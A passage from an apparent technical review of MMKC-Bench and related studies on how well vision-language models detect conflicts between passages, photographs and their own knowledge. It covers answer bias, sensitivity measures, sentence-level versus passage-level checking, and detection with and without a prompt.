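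It is hard to tell whether this happened. Jia and colleagues print the prompts they used to summarise articles and write false passages, but neither version of the paper nor the project's web page gives the wording of the detection question.

The scores are consistent with the models having interpreted the question differently. Qwen catches 87% of wrong names and 51% of wrong facts, as one would expect from a model that mainly compares the passage with the photograph. InternVL3 catches 44% of wrong names and 67% of wrong facts, which looks more like checking the passage against memory. But Qwen may just have learned fewer birth years and company founders, and InternVL3 may be worse at recognising buildings. Asking each model both questions about the same items would help to decide between these explanations. A model that had interpreted the task as a comparison with the photograph would catch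 many more wrong facts when the question asked about its knowledge, while a model that hadn't learned the facts would not.

The safest design would use two questions and score them separately. The first is whether the image shows anything in the passage to be false, and the second is whether the model judges anything in the passage to be false for other reasons. The correct answers would then be "yes" to both questions for the Opera House item, and "no" to the first and "yes" to the second for the Musk item.

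### Leanings towards "yes" and "no"

Vision-language models are known to answer "yes" too often. *Q-Bench+* (2024), which tests how well models judge the visual quality of images, found that every model it tested was more accurate when the right answer was "yes". Since 62% of its yes-or-no questions had that answer, the bias also inflated the scores. *Q-Bench+* corrected for this by averaging the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions, as MMKC-Bench does. This keeps models from gaining by favouring the more common answer, but it doesn't make them less biased.

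Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured the bias toward "yes" in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. They used benchmarks that pair prompts differing slightly in image or wording, so that the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match captions that differ only in word order to the right images, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time. It answered 53% of the prompts correctly, but got both prompts in a pair right only 7% of the time.

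That second score, paired accuracy, would suit MMKC-Bench because every altered passage has an original. A model would get credit only for answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero instead of 50%. Based on the published rates, paired accuracy for entity recognition must be between 39% and 44% for InternVL3 and between 61% and 73% for GPT-4o mini.

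Some of LLaVA's errors came from its tendency to answer "yes". Chan and colleagues changed the later layers of its language model to redirect attention from the start of the input, before the image, to the image and the question. (Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes at each step.) The share of "yes" answers on Winoground fell from 95% to 75%, and paired accuracy rose from 7% to 20%. The same change made LLaVA worse on MME, a benchmark with many questions about recognising landmarks, films and artworks. Before the change, LLaVA leaned towards "no" on MME, answering "yes" to 42% of prompts when "yes" was correct for half of them.

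Training can also reverse a model's bias toward one answer. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, another paired benchmark. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, they answered "no" more often than "yes". *VaPR* attributes the change to improved perception and reasoning, but favouring "no" is also a bias on a benchmark where half the correct answers are "yes".

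#### Why "yes" means something different here

Despite this history, the models in MMKC-Bench answered "no" too often in 8 of the 12 cases. The reason may be that answering "yes" to the conflict question means rejecting the passage, whereas answering "yes" when asked whether there is a dog in the picture means accepting the tester's suggestion. A model that tends to accept whatever text it receives will therefore answer "no" to the conflict question.

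*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates three things that coincide in a yes-or-no answer: the verdict on the proposition, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of that option in the prompt. Ten leading language models judged twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Bias was widespread but varied in form between models, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer rather than the moral verdict. The study used no images, but the same confusion could arise with any yes-or-no question.

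A tester can check for a bias towards "yes" in the conflict test by reversing the question and asking whether the passage and the image agree. A model biased towards the word "yes" will then report fewer conflicts, while one biased towards accepting the passage will report about the same number. Averaging the results of the two questions cancels most of the word bias. Jia and colleagues published only one set of results per model, so the biases in their data could come from either source.

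In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) ran a reversal of this kind on eight open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They used 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph had the same colour or material. For each pair, they asked once whether the two were the same and once whether they were different. A consistent model would give opposite answers, but on 31.4% of the questions the answers were inconsistent. If conflict questions behaved similarly, nearly a third of the verdicts would depend on how the tester phrased the question.

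Even closely related models tended towards different answers. Qwen3.5, a newer relative of the Qwen model in MMKC-Bench, was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched. InternVL3.5 was right on 51.8% of the differing pairs and 76.2% of the matching ones. Three-quarters of the pairs differed, so Qwen3.5's tendency to answer "different" helped it reach the highest accuracy of the eight models, 79.1%. Always answering "different" would have scored about 75%.

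Averaging the two rates, as MMKC-Bench does, puts InternVL3.5 ahead of Qwen3.5, 64% to 61%. Calculating d′ from the same rates puts Qwen3.5 ahead again, about 1.2 to 0.8. The rankings differ because the average penalises a strong leaning towards one answer, while d′ tries to discount it. The average describes how well a model does with its present threshold, and d′ estimates how well it could do with a better one.

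Wu and Latecki also checked whether the wrong answers came from poor perception. They asked each model to describe the two things separately, without mentioning a comparison, and then used a fixed rule to compare the descriptions. When a model had answered the original question wrongly, comparing its descriptions gave the right answer 66.3% of the time. Showing the model enlarged crops of the two things raised accuracy on the original question by only 1.1 points. A wrong "yes" or "no" is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to see something. Comparing colours is much simpler than checking a passage, but the same method would work for the Opera House. An evaluator would separately ask what the building is and what the passage calls it, then compare the two answers.

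#### How far a prompt can move the threshold

A measured bias depends on both the model and the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows this for language models judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The prompt stated what share of the texts came from AI, and raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold in favour of answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer regardless of the stated share. In the 14 comparisons where no condition produced nearly uniform answers, sensitivity (d′) changed by only 0.10 on average.

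Across all 72 comparisons, c changed by an average of 1.19, about the same as the 1.18 difference between InternVL3 and GPT-4o mini on misnamed subjects. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one sentence in the prompt about how common conflicts are might make InternVL3 answer much as GPT-4o mini does, with more false alarms. This is another reason a detection score is hard to interpret without its prompt.

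### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on MMKC-Bench's yes-or-no question. Related tests this year suggest that how well models detect contradictions when asked directly depends heavily on the material.

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the writing on signs and shopfronts in photographs so that it pointed to a different part of the world from the buildings and streets around it. In their main test, they asked 20 models where each photograph was taken, and the misleading signs raised the median error from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. They also asked two models directly whether the text and the scene agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35.2% of the conflicts, and GPT-4o mini flagged 13.9%.

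GPT-4o mini detected between 76% and 88% of the conflicts in MMKC-Bench. The signs are harder because the text is part of the image, and the model has to infer from architecture and roads that a place name doesn't belong. The passage also contains no leftover fact that reveals the alteration. The 13.9% is only a hit rate, so it could reflect either poor sensitivity or a strong bias toward answering that the text and scene agree. Those two problems would need different fixes.

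Asking about a conflict may also change how a model handles it. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense. Each picture came with a question and a sentence supporting the ordinary but wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% even when instructed to prioritize the image. It scored 73.5% when instructed to keep the evidence from the text and the image separate and to state whether they conflicted.

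That prompt changed more than one thing, so the question about conflict may not account for all of the improvement. The starting score was also unusually low. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on 100 of the pictures when GPT-4o wrote the false sentences instead of Gemini 3 Flash. The style of a false passage can evidently matter as much as its content, and GPT-4o wrote all of the false passages in MMKC-Bench.

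## Full passage against single sentence

The detection scores so far come from the full-evidence setting. Jia and colleagues also asked the same yes-or-no question about a single sentence from the passage.

The Musk item shows how much text this removes. In the prompt that Jia and colleagues used to create such items, the passage has four short sentences. They name the man in the image as Musk, give his year of birth, and describe him as an American and a businessman. The model has to find one false statement among four when it receives the full passage, but only has to judge something like "Musk was born in 1974" when it receives a single sentence.

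Jia and colleagues do not specify whether the photograph still accompanies the sentence or which sentence the model receives when the evidence is consistent. Both details affect what this setting measures. For example, the model must recognise a face to judge "The person in the image is Musk", but it can judge "Musk was born in 1971" by recalling a date.

### What changes when the text gets shorter

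A shorter text contains fewer claims, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects the claim that Musk is an American, it may flag the original passage, but that error gives it no reason to flag a sentence about his birth. A false year is also easier to miss among three true statements than on its own.

The rest of the passage can also help, because its opening sentence connects the name to the photograph and its other facts help identify the person named. For example, "Michael Jordan was born in 1956" is false of the basketball player but true of the computer scientist, and a sentence about his occupation would show which one is meant.

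In MMKC-Bench's example, every sentence repeats Musk's name, so a sentence taken from the passage still has a clear subject. Ordinary prose also uses pronouns, which can be unclear without the rest of the passage. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), which describes a method for correcting image captions, includes a prompt for splitting text into separate statements. Its example turns "He is tall, thin, and pale" into "He is tall", "He is thin" and "He is pale". A model can match "he" to the man in the photograph if there is only one, but with two men there may be no definite answer to whether the statement contradicts the image.

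Shortening the text can change the right answer. For example, the passage that calls the White House the Empire State Building conflicts with its photograph, but its sentence saying that the Empire State Building is in the United States is true on its own.

Jia and colleagues report single-sentence results only for entity knowledge and give no reason. One reason may be that changing one fact makes one sentence clearly false, whereas changing a name affects every sentence in a different way. The visual-semantic items would gain little from the single-sentence setting, since a description such as "This is a gesture of rejection" is already a single sentence.

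### The single-sentence scores

The table compares hit rates, false-alarm rates and accuracy for entity knowledge in the two settings.

| Model | Hits, passage → sentence | False alarms, passage → sentence | Accuracy, passage → sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% → 65% | 11% → 24% | 70% → 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 67% → 35% | 2% → 8% | 82% → 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% → 61% | 34% → 18% | 71% → 72% |
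| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 72% | 25% → 15% | 72% → 79% |

With a single sentence instead of the full evidence, accuracy rose for three of the four models, by seven points for Gemini, and fell by 18 points for InternVL3. Average accuracy fell by about two points, entirely because of InternVL3. Jia and colleagues describe single-sentence accuracy as "comparable to or slightly lower than" accuracy with the full evidence, which is a poor description of these figures.

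They may have compared the single-sentence scores with each model's overall score in the full-evidence setting. By that comparison, Qwen, InternVL3 and GPT-4o mini score 4 to 11 points lower with one sentence. But the overall scores include misnamed buildings and misread gestures, so the two sets of scores differ in the kind of error as well as the amount of text.

Qwen and GPT-4o mini had almost the same accuracy with one sentence as with the full passage, but their answers changed a great deal. Qwen answered "yes" more often with one sentence, which raised both its hits and its false alarms. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" less often and had fewer of both. Gemini improved on both hits and false alarms, and InternVL3 got worse on both. InternVL3's sensitivity (d′) was by far the highest of the four models with the full passage, at 2.5, but the lowest with one sentence, at 1.0.

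Shortening the text had no general effect across the four models, though four may be too few to reveal one. The results also concern conflicts between text and memory, so they are limited evidence of whether a shorter text makes it easier to compare words with a picture. Testing that would require single-sentence scores for the misnamed subjects, perhaps using only the sentence that names them.

### Whether models judge a passage one sentence at a time

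A passage conflicts with what a model knows if any sentence in it does. A simple way to judge the passage is therefore to check each sentence separately and answer "yes" if any seems false. The single-sentence scores can be used to predict how well this would work.

InternVL3 flags 35% of false sentences and 8% of true ones. Suppose that these rates apply to every sentence and that its errors on different sentences are independent. For a passage with one false sentence and three true ones, the chance that it flags at least one is:

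1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.08)³ ≈ 0.49

For a passage with four true sentences, it is:

1 − (1 − 0.08)⁴ ≈ 0.28

With the full passage, InternVL3's measured detection rate was 0.67, higher than predicted, and its false-alarm rate was 0.02, far lower than predicted. The same calculation doesn't match the other models' results either.

| Model | Hits, predicted / measured | False alarms, predicted / measured |
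|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85% / 51% | 67% / 11% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49% / 67% | 28% / 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% / 76% | 55% / 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% / 69% | 48% / 25% |

All four models had fewer false alarms than predicted. They were also more accurate overall, scoring between 70% and 82% when independent checking would have given between 59% and 68%.

The independence assumption is doubtful. A model that has a lot of information about Musk will probably classify all four sentences correctly, and one that misidentifies him may get several wrong. Errors clustered this way would leave fewer passages with at least one false alarm.

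For InternVL3, however, overlapping errors can't explain the gap. The three unchanged sentences also appear in the original passage, which InternVL3 flagged only 2% of the time. It caught the false sentence on its own 35% of the time. If it judged each sentence the same way regardless of the surrounding text, its hit rate on the full passage would be at most 37%. The actual rate was 67%, so InternVL3 must have treated the false sentence differently when the rest of the passage was there.

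Qwen's results, by contrast, suggest that it flags a false sentence less often inside a passage than on its own. If it flagged both equally often, its hit rate with the passage would be at least 65%, but it was 51%. GPT-4o mini's results are consistent with checking one sentence at a time and making overlapping errors. Gemini's hit rate is three percentage points too low to fit that explanation, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

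Several things could have helped InternVL3. The other sentences may have made it easier to recall facts about the person or brand, or the photograph may have been missing from the single-sentence test. The model may also have a different threshold for very short texts, although this would not explain why both of its error rates got worse. A tester could separate these explanations by starting with the false sentence, then adding the photograph, the sentence that identifies the subject, and the remaining facts one at a time.

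### The text-only test

Jia and colleagues say their slightly lower single-sentence scores are consistent with the text-only results of Wang and colleagues, whose work inspired the setting, but the two tests narrow different things.

Wang and colleagues had a language model list subjects from 20 fields, such as biology and music, and kept 9,083 after removing duplicates. For each one, they prompted the model being tested with "Give me some context about {entity} in 50 words" and treated the answer as a record of the model's knowledge. To create a conflict, they replaced a detail such as a date, person or place in 3,080 of these answers. In the other 6,003, they replaced the main subject with another from the same field.

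This design has an advantage over MMKC-Bench because the model itself wrote the original passage. MMKC-Bench takes its original passages from Wikipedia, and the model may never have learned the relevant fact. The model could still have made something up in its own passage, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

They set three tasks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as their main model.

- In the first, the model received either the original or the altered passage and had to say whether it conflicted with what it knew.
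- In the second, it also received a question about the passage and had to say whether there was a conflict "regarding the answer to the question". The right answer was "yes" only if the passage was altered and the question concerned the altered part.
- In the third, it had to answer a question twice, once from the passage and once from its own knowledge.

#### Results for the whole passage and for one answer

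On the first task, GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly always right when it reported a conflict (precision 0.999), but it found only 14% of the conflicts (recall 0.144). Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, raised recall to 0.639 and left precision almost unchanged, so F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.779.

With the same chain-of-thought method, F1 was only 0.519 on the second task. Precision fell to 0.843 and recall to 0.375. The model often missed a conflict even though the question pointed to the disputed detail.

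The change in F1 between the two tasks depended on the prompt. With the plain question, F1 fell only slightly, from 0.251 to 0.242. With four solved examples, it rose slightly, from 0.520 to 0.541. The best method on the second task had the model ask and answer its own intermediate questions first. It reached 0.621, not far below its 0.653 on the first task.

Some of the second task's items were also flawed. Human annotators found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of the items they checked for the first task but only 83.5% for the second. When a detail isn't unique to the subject, such as the title "chief scientist" when several people hold it, the altered text may not contradict anything.

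The wording of the question also mattered more on the second task. Wang and colleagues tried four wordings, including one that asked whether the information was consistent with what the model knew. With solved examples in the prompt, F1 ranged from 0.529 to 0.734 on the first task and from 0.143 to 0.541 on the second. Chain-of-thought prompting made the results much more stable on both tasks. Further training on political science examples raised F1 on geology examples to 0.953 for the first task, but only to 0.745 for the second.

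The third task was the hardest with a plain prompt, which produced both correct answers 3.1% of the time. The best prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo raised this to 56.9%, and GPT-4 reached 65.6%.

#### Narrowing the question or the evidence

Wang and colleagues kept the whole passage in their second task and narrowed the question, whereas Jia and colleagues removed most of the passage and kept the question general.

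| Test | Text the model receives | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first task | Whole passage | Any conflict with what it knows |
| Wang and colleagues, second task | Whole passage and a question | A conflict about the answer to that question |
| MMKC-Bench, full evidence | Whole passage, with an image | Any conflict |
| MMKC-Bench, single sentence | One sentence | Any conflict in that sentence |

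In the second task, the model has to find the part of the passage that is relevant to the question, and answer "no" if a real contradiction lies elsewhere. In MMKC-Bench's single-sentence setting, the tester has already selected the text to check. A drop on the full-passage task is therefore no reason to expect a drop in the single-sentence setting, and the results for Qwen, GPT-4o mini and Gemini show none there.

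#### Checking each sentence in turn

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to the single-sentence setting. They instructed the model to recall information about the subject and then split the passage into sentences. The model compared the sentences with this information one at a time where possible, then judged the rest against all its other knowledge. It had to explain its reasoning at every stage after the first.

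This method had the highest F1 of any prompt on the first task, 0.802. It found more conflicts than chain-of-thought prompting, with a recall of 0.728, but its precision was lower, at 0.893 compared with 0.998. Since there was one altered passage for every original, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 9%, compared with about 0.1% for chain-of-thought prompting. The method makes several checks and answers "yes" if any fails, so one would expect more false alarms.

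The gain also depends on the score used. Both methods score about 82% if we average accuracy on altered and original passages, as MMKC-Bench does. Sentence-by-sentence checking would suit someone who worries more about missing conflicts than about raising needless warnings.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these experiments that a model's ability to find conflicts depends on the length of the text. Their evidence is thin because they requested about 50 words for every passage, so they didn't compare short passages with long ones. A simpler prompt that also broke down the passage scored 0.768, slightly less than chain-of-thought prompting. Their results show that the model detected a changed main subject more easily than a changed detail. A changed subject can make several statements in the passage false at once, but it is also more prominent.

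### Checking descriptions of images

Research on image descriptions tests whether a model can compare a sentence with a picture, which MMKC-Bench's single-sentence results don't. Vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't in an image or get a colour or number wrong, errors that researchers call hallucinations. A second model can detect these errors by comparing the description with the image. The text comes from a model instead of a retrieval system, but the conflict between text and image is of the same kind.

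#### One sentence at a time

For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions from a range of models and had people check each sentence against its image. They excluded sentences the annotators couldn't verify, such as those about smells or very small objects. This left about 104,300 sentences, of which 16,800 contained an error. The models made these errors themselves, so the benchmark avoids the artificial edits used in MMKC-Bench.

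Each detector received the image and only one sentence of the description, and rated how well the two matched from 0 to 100. Saito and colleagues scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) | 72.1% |
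| GPT-4o | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4% |

Some contradictions are hard to find even when the detector is given only one sentence. Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the description. GPT-5 scored 85.4% on descriptions from ShareGPT, an older model, but 60.4% on those from Gemini 3 Pro. No detector scored above 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro itself scored 54.2%. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones tend to be subtle. Detectors also tend to favour their own descriptions.

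Saito and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to accept sentences from the beginning of a description, whether or not they were correct. If the detector is given each sentence alone, it has no direct information about the sentence's position, so the cause is probably something about the sentences themselves. For example, descriptions often begin with the main subject of a picture, and a detector may accept a sentence because the subject is right, even if a detail is wrong.

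In MMKC-Bench, the opening sentence identifies the subject. A similar tendency there would make detectors accept wrong names too often, though nobody appears to have tested this.

#### One claim at a time

A single sentence can contain several claims, and some methods separate these too. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to split each description into self-contained claims that could be checked individually. Image descriptions contained 4.2 claims on average. An object-detection program checked whether the objects were present, and three vision-language models voted on colours, relationships and events. GPT-5.2 then judged each claim using all the evidence.

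The full system had a macro-F1 of 82.95% on image descriptions, which is the average of the F1 scores for false and true claims. Removing the step that separates the claims lowered the score to 75.02%, and replacing the group of checkers lowered it to 77.64%. This is better evidence for checking smaller pieces than the MMKC-Bench results, because the image is present and the errors concern what it shows.

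Dividing the text can also lose information. Yang and colleagues compared the claims GPT-4.1 extracted from 300 descriptions with those people extracted. For image tasks, GPT-4.1 covered 96% of the human claims. Its instructions required each claim to be grammatically self-contained, which should prevent claims such as "He is pale" that don't identify who "he" is.

*A Glance Is All You Need* shows a simpler way to check each claim. Its method gives a vision-language model the image and asks "True or False?" about one claim. Instead of using only the model's answer, it compares the probabilities of the two words:

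h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

Here, ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. A high h means the model did not clearly favour "true", and the method removes claims whose h is above a chosen threshold. A tester could use the same approach with MMKC-Bench to distinguish a confident "no conflict" from one that was only slightly more probable than "yes".

#### From claims back to a whole description

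A user may want to know whether the whole description is accurate, so the individual verdicts have to be combined. In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), one false claim makes a segment of text false, and one false segment makes the whole response false. The calculation for InternVL3 uses the same rule, and the effect on false alarms is the same.

The system built by Yang and colleagues correctly accepts 82.7% of true claims in image descriptions. If its errors were independent, it would accept all four claims in an accurate description only 47% of the time and raise at least one false alarm in the other 53% of cases. The errors probably overlap, which would reduce the share of descriptions with false alarms, but a system can still score well on individual claims and poorly on whole passages.

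Detectors may perform about equally well on claims and on slightly longer segments. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that one trained detector had an F1 of 85.5% for claims and 85.2% for segments on the same benchmark. Recall was about three points lower for segments, and precision was about two points higher.

Another reason for fact-checkers to divide up a text is that a single verdict on a long claim doesn't show which part is wrong or which source contradicts it. Tang, Chen and colleagues address this in *M3D* by judging each aspect of a claim separately against a collection of documents, images, videos and audio recordings.

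### Finding the contradiction

The yes-or-no question in MMKC-Bench doesn't require the model to say what is wrong. A model could answer "yes" to the Musk passage because it wrongly thinks he isn't a businessman, and the benchmark would count the answer as correct. The single-sentence setting reduces this problem by removing the other facts. Asking the model to point out the error would solve it more directly.

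In *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) introduced inconsistencies into real web pages, slides and posters. In one example, a product page gives the brand as IKEA in one place and Lorell everywhere else. OpenAI's o1 model proposed 2,534 such changes. After automatic checks and editing, human experts reviewed 747 of the results and kept 534.

In *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, the model is told that the page contains an error and has to identify the one or two elements responsible. There are no consistent pages, so the score measures only whether the model can find a known error, not how often it raises false alarms.

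| Model | Describes the error freely | Chooses from a list of elements |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.6% | 22.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.2% | 15.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 51% of the false facts in MMKC-Bench's full passages. It found fewer than one in five errors in the documents here, even though the question specified that there was one. These documents are much more complicated than a four-sentence passage, averaging about 25 elements each, but the gap suggests that detecting an error can be much easier than identifying it. o1 may have had an advantage because it also proposed the errors.

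Yan and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that additional material makes contradictions harder to find. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of elements increased. GPT-4o found 42.6% of the errors in office documents, which had about 9 elements on average, but 25.0% of those on web pages, which had about 39. The two kinds of document differ in other ways, so the number of elements may not explain the whole gap.

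Listing the elements in words raised GPT-4o's score by almost 15 points but barely helped o1. GPT-4o may therefore have missed some errors because it failed to read or locate the relevant parts of the page, rather than because it couldn't recognise a contradiction between them.

GPT-5 with high reasoning was among the models that struggled with the real inconsistencies Selch and colleagues collected, so newer models still found this kind of task difficult in 2025. Their benchmark tests whether a model can identify an inconsistency, propose a correction, and match the two parts of a paper that disagree.

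### Combining several clues

Factors besides the amount of text make a contradiction hard to find. *CrossCheck-Bench* has 15 tasks that use online product listings, and its three levels also differ in how many skills and clues a task requires.

The lowest level tests single skills, such as reading a brand name or deciding whether two logos are the same. The middle level requires two or three skills together. In one task, the model is shown a product and a brand name and must determine whether the brand sells that kind of product. The highest level adds rules and background knowledge. For example, the model must determine whether a seller has deliberately hidden a logo, or is using a famous brand's name to sell something the brand doesn't make.

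The accompanying paper reports a decline across the levels and illustrates it with GPT-4.1's scores of 85.3% at the lowest level and 75.7% at the highest. However, each score is for a single task, and averaging all the tasks at each level gives a different pattern.

| | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 73% |
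| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59% | 66% | 59% |
| Human experts | 93% | 95% | 88% |

All 13 models did better at the middle level than at the lowest. Eleven of them did worst at the highest level, which supports the weaker claim that tasks needing rules and several clues are usually the hardest. Even this comparison is rough because some tasks have two possible answers and others have three or four, so the chance of guessing correctly varies.

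Comparing two of the middle-level tasks is more informative. In one, the model picks which of four products has the same style as a given product. In the other, it decides whether two listings are for exactly the same product, which also requires it to consider numerical details. Average accuracy was 81.2% on the first and 64.4% on the second, even though the second has only three options and so is easier to guess.

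Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy on the rule-based tasks only from 49.1% to 50.8%. In a two-stage method, the model first gave a tentative answer with its reasons, then received the image again with the relevant areas marked. This raised accuracy to 53.5%. A similar method that Yan and colleagues tried on their documents improved GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points, while simply marking the elements on the page improved it by 5.3 points.

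## Detection when the question does not mention a conflict

A traveller who photographs the Sydney Opera House and asks an assistant when the building opened does not ask whether the retrieved article is about the right building. If the article is about a different one, the traveller will find out only if the model points this out unprompted. The yes-or-no question in MMKC-Bench sets an easier task because it prompts the model to look for a possible conflict.

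Mentioning a possible conflict in the question could affect detection in two ways. It could make the model compare the passage with the photograph when it otherwise would not have, which would raise its sensitivity (d′). It could also make the model more likely to report a conflict whether or not one exists, which would produce more hits and more false alarms. When the user asks only for a date, there is some reason for the model to answer without mentioning a conflict. Telling the two effects apart requires consistent items as well as conflicting ones, and most tests of unprompted detection include no consistent items.

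### An ordinary question with a way to object

*CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tests models with ordinary questions about images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed one object or one objective attribute, such as colour, number or material, in each caption. In the example from the prompt, a fluffy white cat on a red couch becomes a black cat. The same model then wrote a question about the altered detail, here the cat's colour, with one answer that fits the photograph, one that fits the altered caption and one that fits neither. The fourth option, "Conflicting information – cannot answer", is correct whenever the caption is false.

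A smaller Gemini model filtered out synonyms, vague questions and subjective words, and a human annotator accepted or rejected each remaining test item. This left 1,289 items, 655 with an altered object and 634 with an altered attribute. Most of these captions should contain fewer clues to the conflict than the passages in MMKC-Bench. For example, a black cat is as plausible as a white one, so the model needs the photograph to detect the change.

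| Model | "Conflicting information" | Answer from the photograph | Answer from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8% | 81.5% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

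The remaining answers were either the one that fits neither source or in the wrong format, which accounted for 20% of LLaVA's.

The last five models avoided the conflict option, choosing it less often than the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini and the Qwen models mostly followed the photograph, while InternVL 1.5 and LLaVA tended to follow the caption. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reported fewer conflicts than the 8-billion-parameter version, which reported 7.1%.

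Even the two leading models caught altered numbers less often than swapped animals. GPT-5 caught 97.3% of the swapped animals but 75.7% of the altered numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 98.7% and 85.8%. GPT-5 caught 68.2% of a separate set of 271 captions that gave a false position, such as left instead of right.

Popordanoska and colleagues also tested seven open models on the original captions, for which the right answer is the one that fits the photograph. InstructBLIP, the best open model on the altered captions, got 42.7% of the original ones right. If all its errors were false reports of a conflict, its false-alarm rate was 57%, close to its hit rate, and its d′ was about 0.2. Its sensitivity could be higher, because some of the errors may have been wrong colours or animals. InternVL 1.5 showed the opposite pattern, getting 92.5% of the original captions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5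 were not tested on the original captions, so their false-alarm rates, and therefore their sensitivity, are unknown.

### Whether the fourth option is a hint

CLASH signals that there may be a conflict, although Popordanoska and colleagues present it as a test of spontaneous detection with no such signal. The fourth option is one signal, and the instructions are a stronger one because they tell the model to choose that option if the image and the description contradict each other. The question itself is about a cat, so CLASH falls somewhere between asking directly about a conflict and ordinary use.

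In a second version of the test, the models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate rose from 13.6% to 39.9%, and Qwen3-VL-30B's from 3.8% to 19.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91.6%. GPT-5 fell to 81.2%, mainly because it left more answers blank. The high scores evidently didn't depend on seeing the conflict option. The list may have hurt weaker models by showing them tempting answers.

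However, the instructions for this version contained the same rule about contradictions. CLASH therefore does not measure the whole effect of the hint, which would take a third run with neither the option nor the rule.

### The same items with and without a warning

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, compared models' responses to the same faulty problems with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. They took maths problems with pictures from two existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o plant an error in the text. One problem, for example, mentions only four rings when the picture shows eight. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each response identified the planted error, and people checked its judgments.

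| Model | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 51.8% |
| Grok 3 | 12.8% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.2% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.4% | 28.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 1.9% | 23.8% |

These figures are for the errors that Yang and colleagues class as inconsistencies between text and picture. The class includes problems that leave out a necessary condition or misuse a term, such as one that gives a square a radius, so not every item is a contradiction like the one in the Opera House example. A response had to identify the error to count, which limits the credit a model could get for guessing that something was wrong. But every problem in the test contained an error, so the test does not show how often the warning would have led the models to find fault with a correct problem.

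Even so, the effect is large and appeared in all ten models tested. When it was not warned, GPT-4o flagged 3.3% of the errors, although its answers relied on the picture over the text in 54.8% of cases. Evidently, it often used the picture without mentioning that the text disagreed.

Prompting a model to check for a conflict doesn't always help. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* tested models on questions that assume something false about a photograph, such as asking the colour of a ball when there is no ball. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered as if the assumption were true 67% of the time. When the prompt also asked it to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned, the rate fell to 50%. The same request left GPT-4o at 57% and raised the rate for a small Qwen2-VL model from 41% to 60%.

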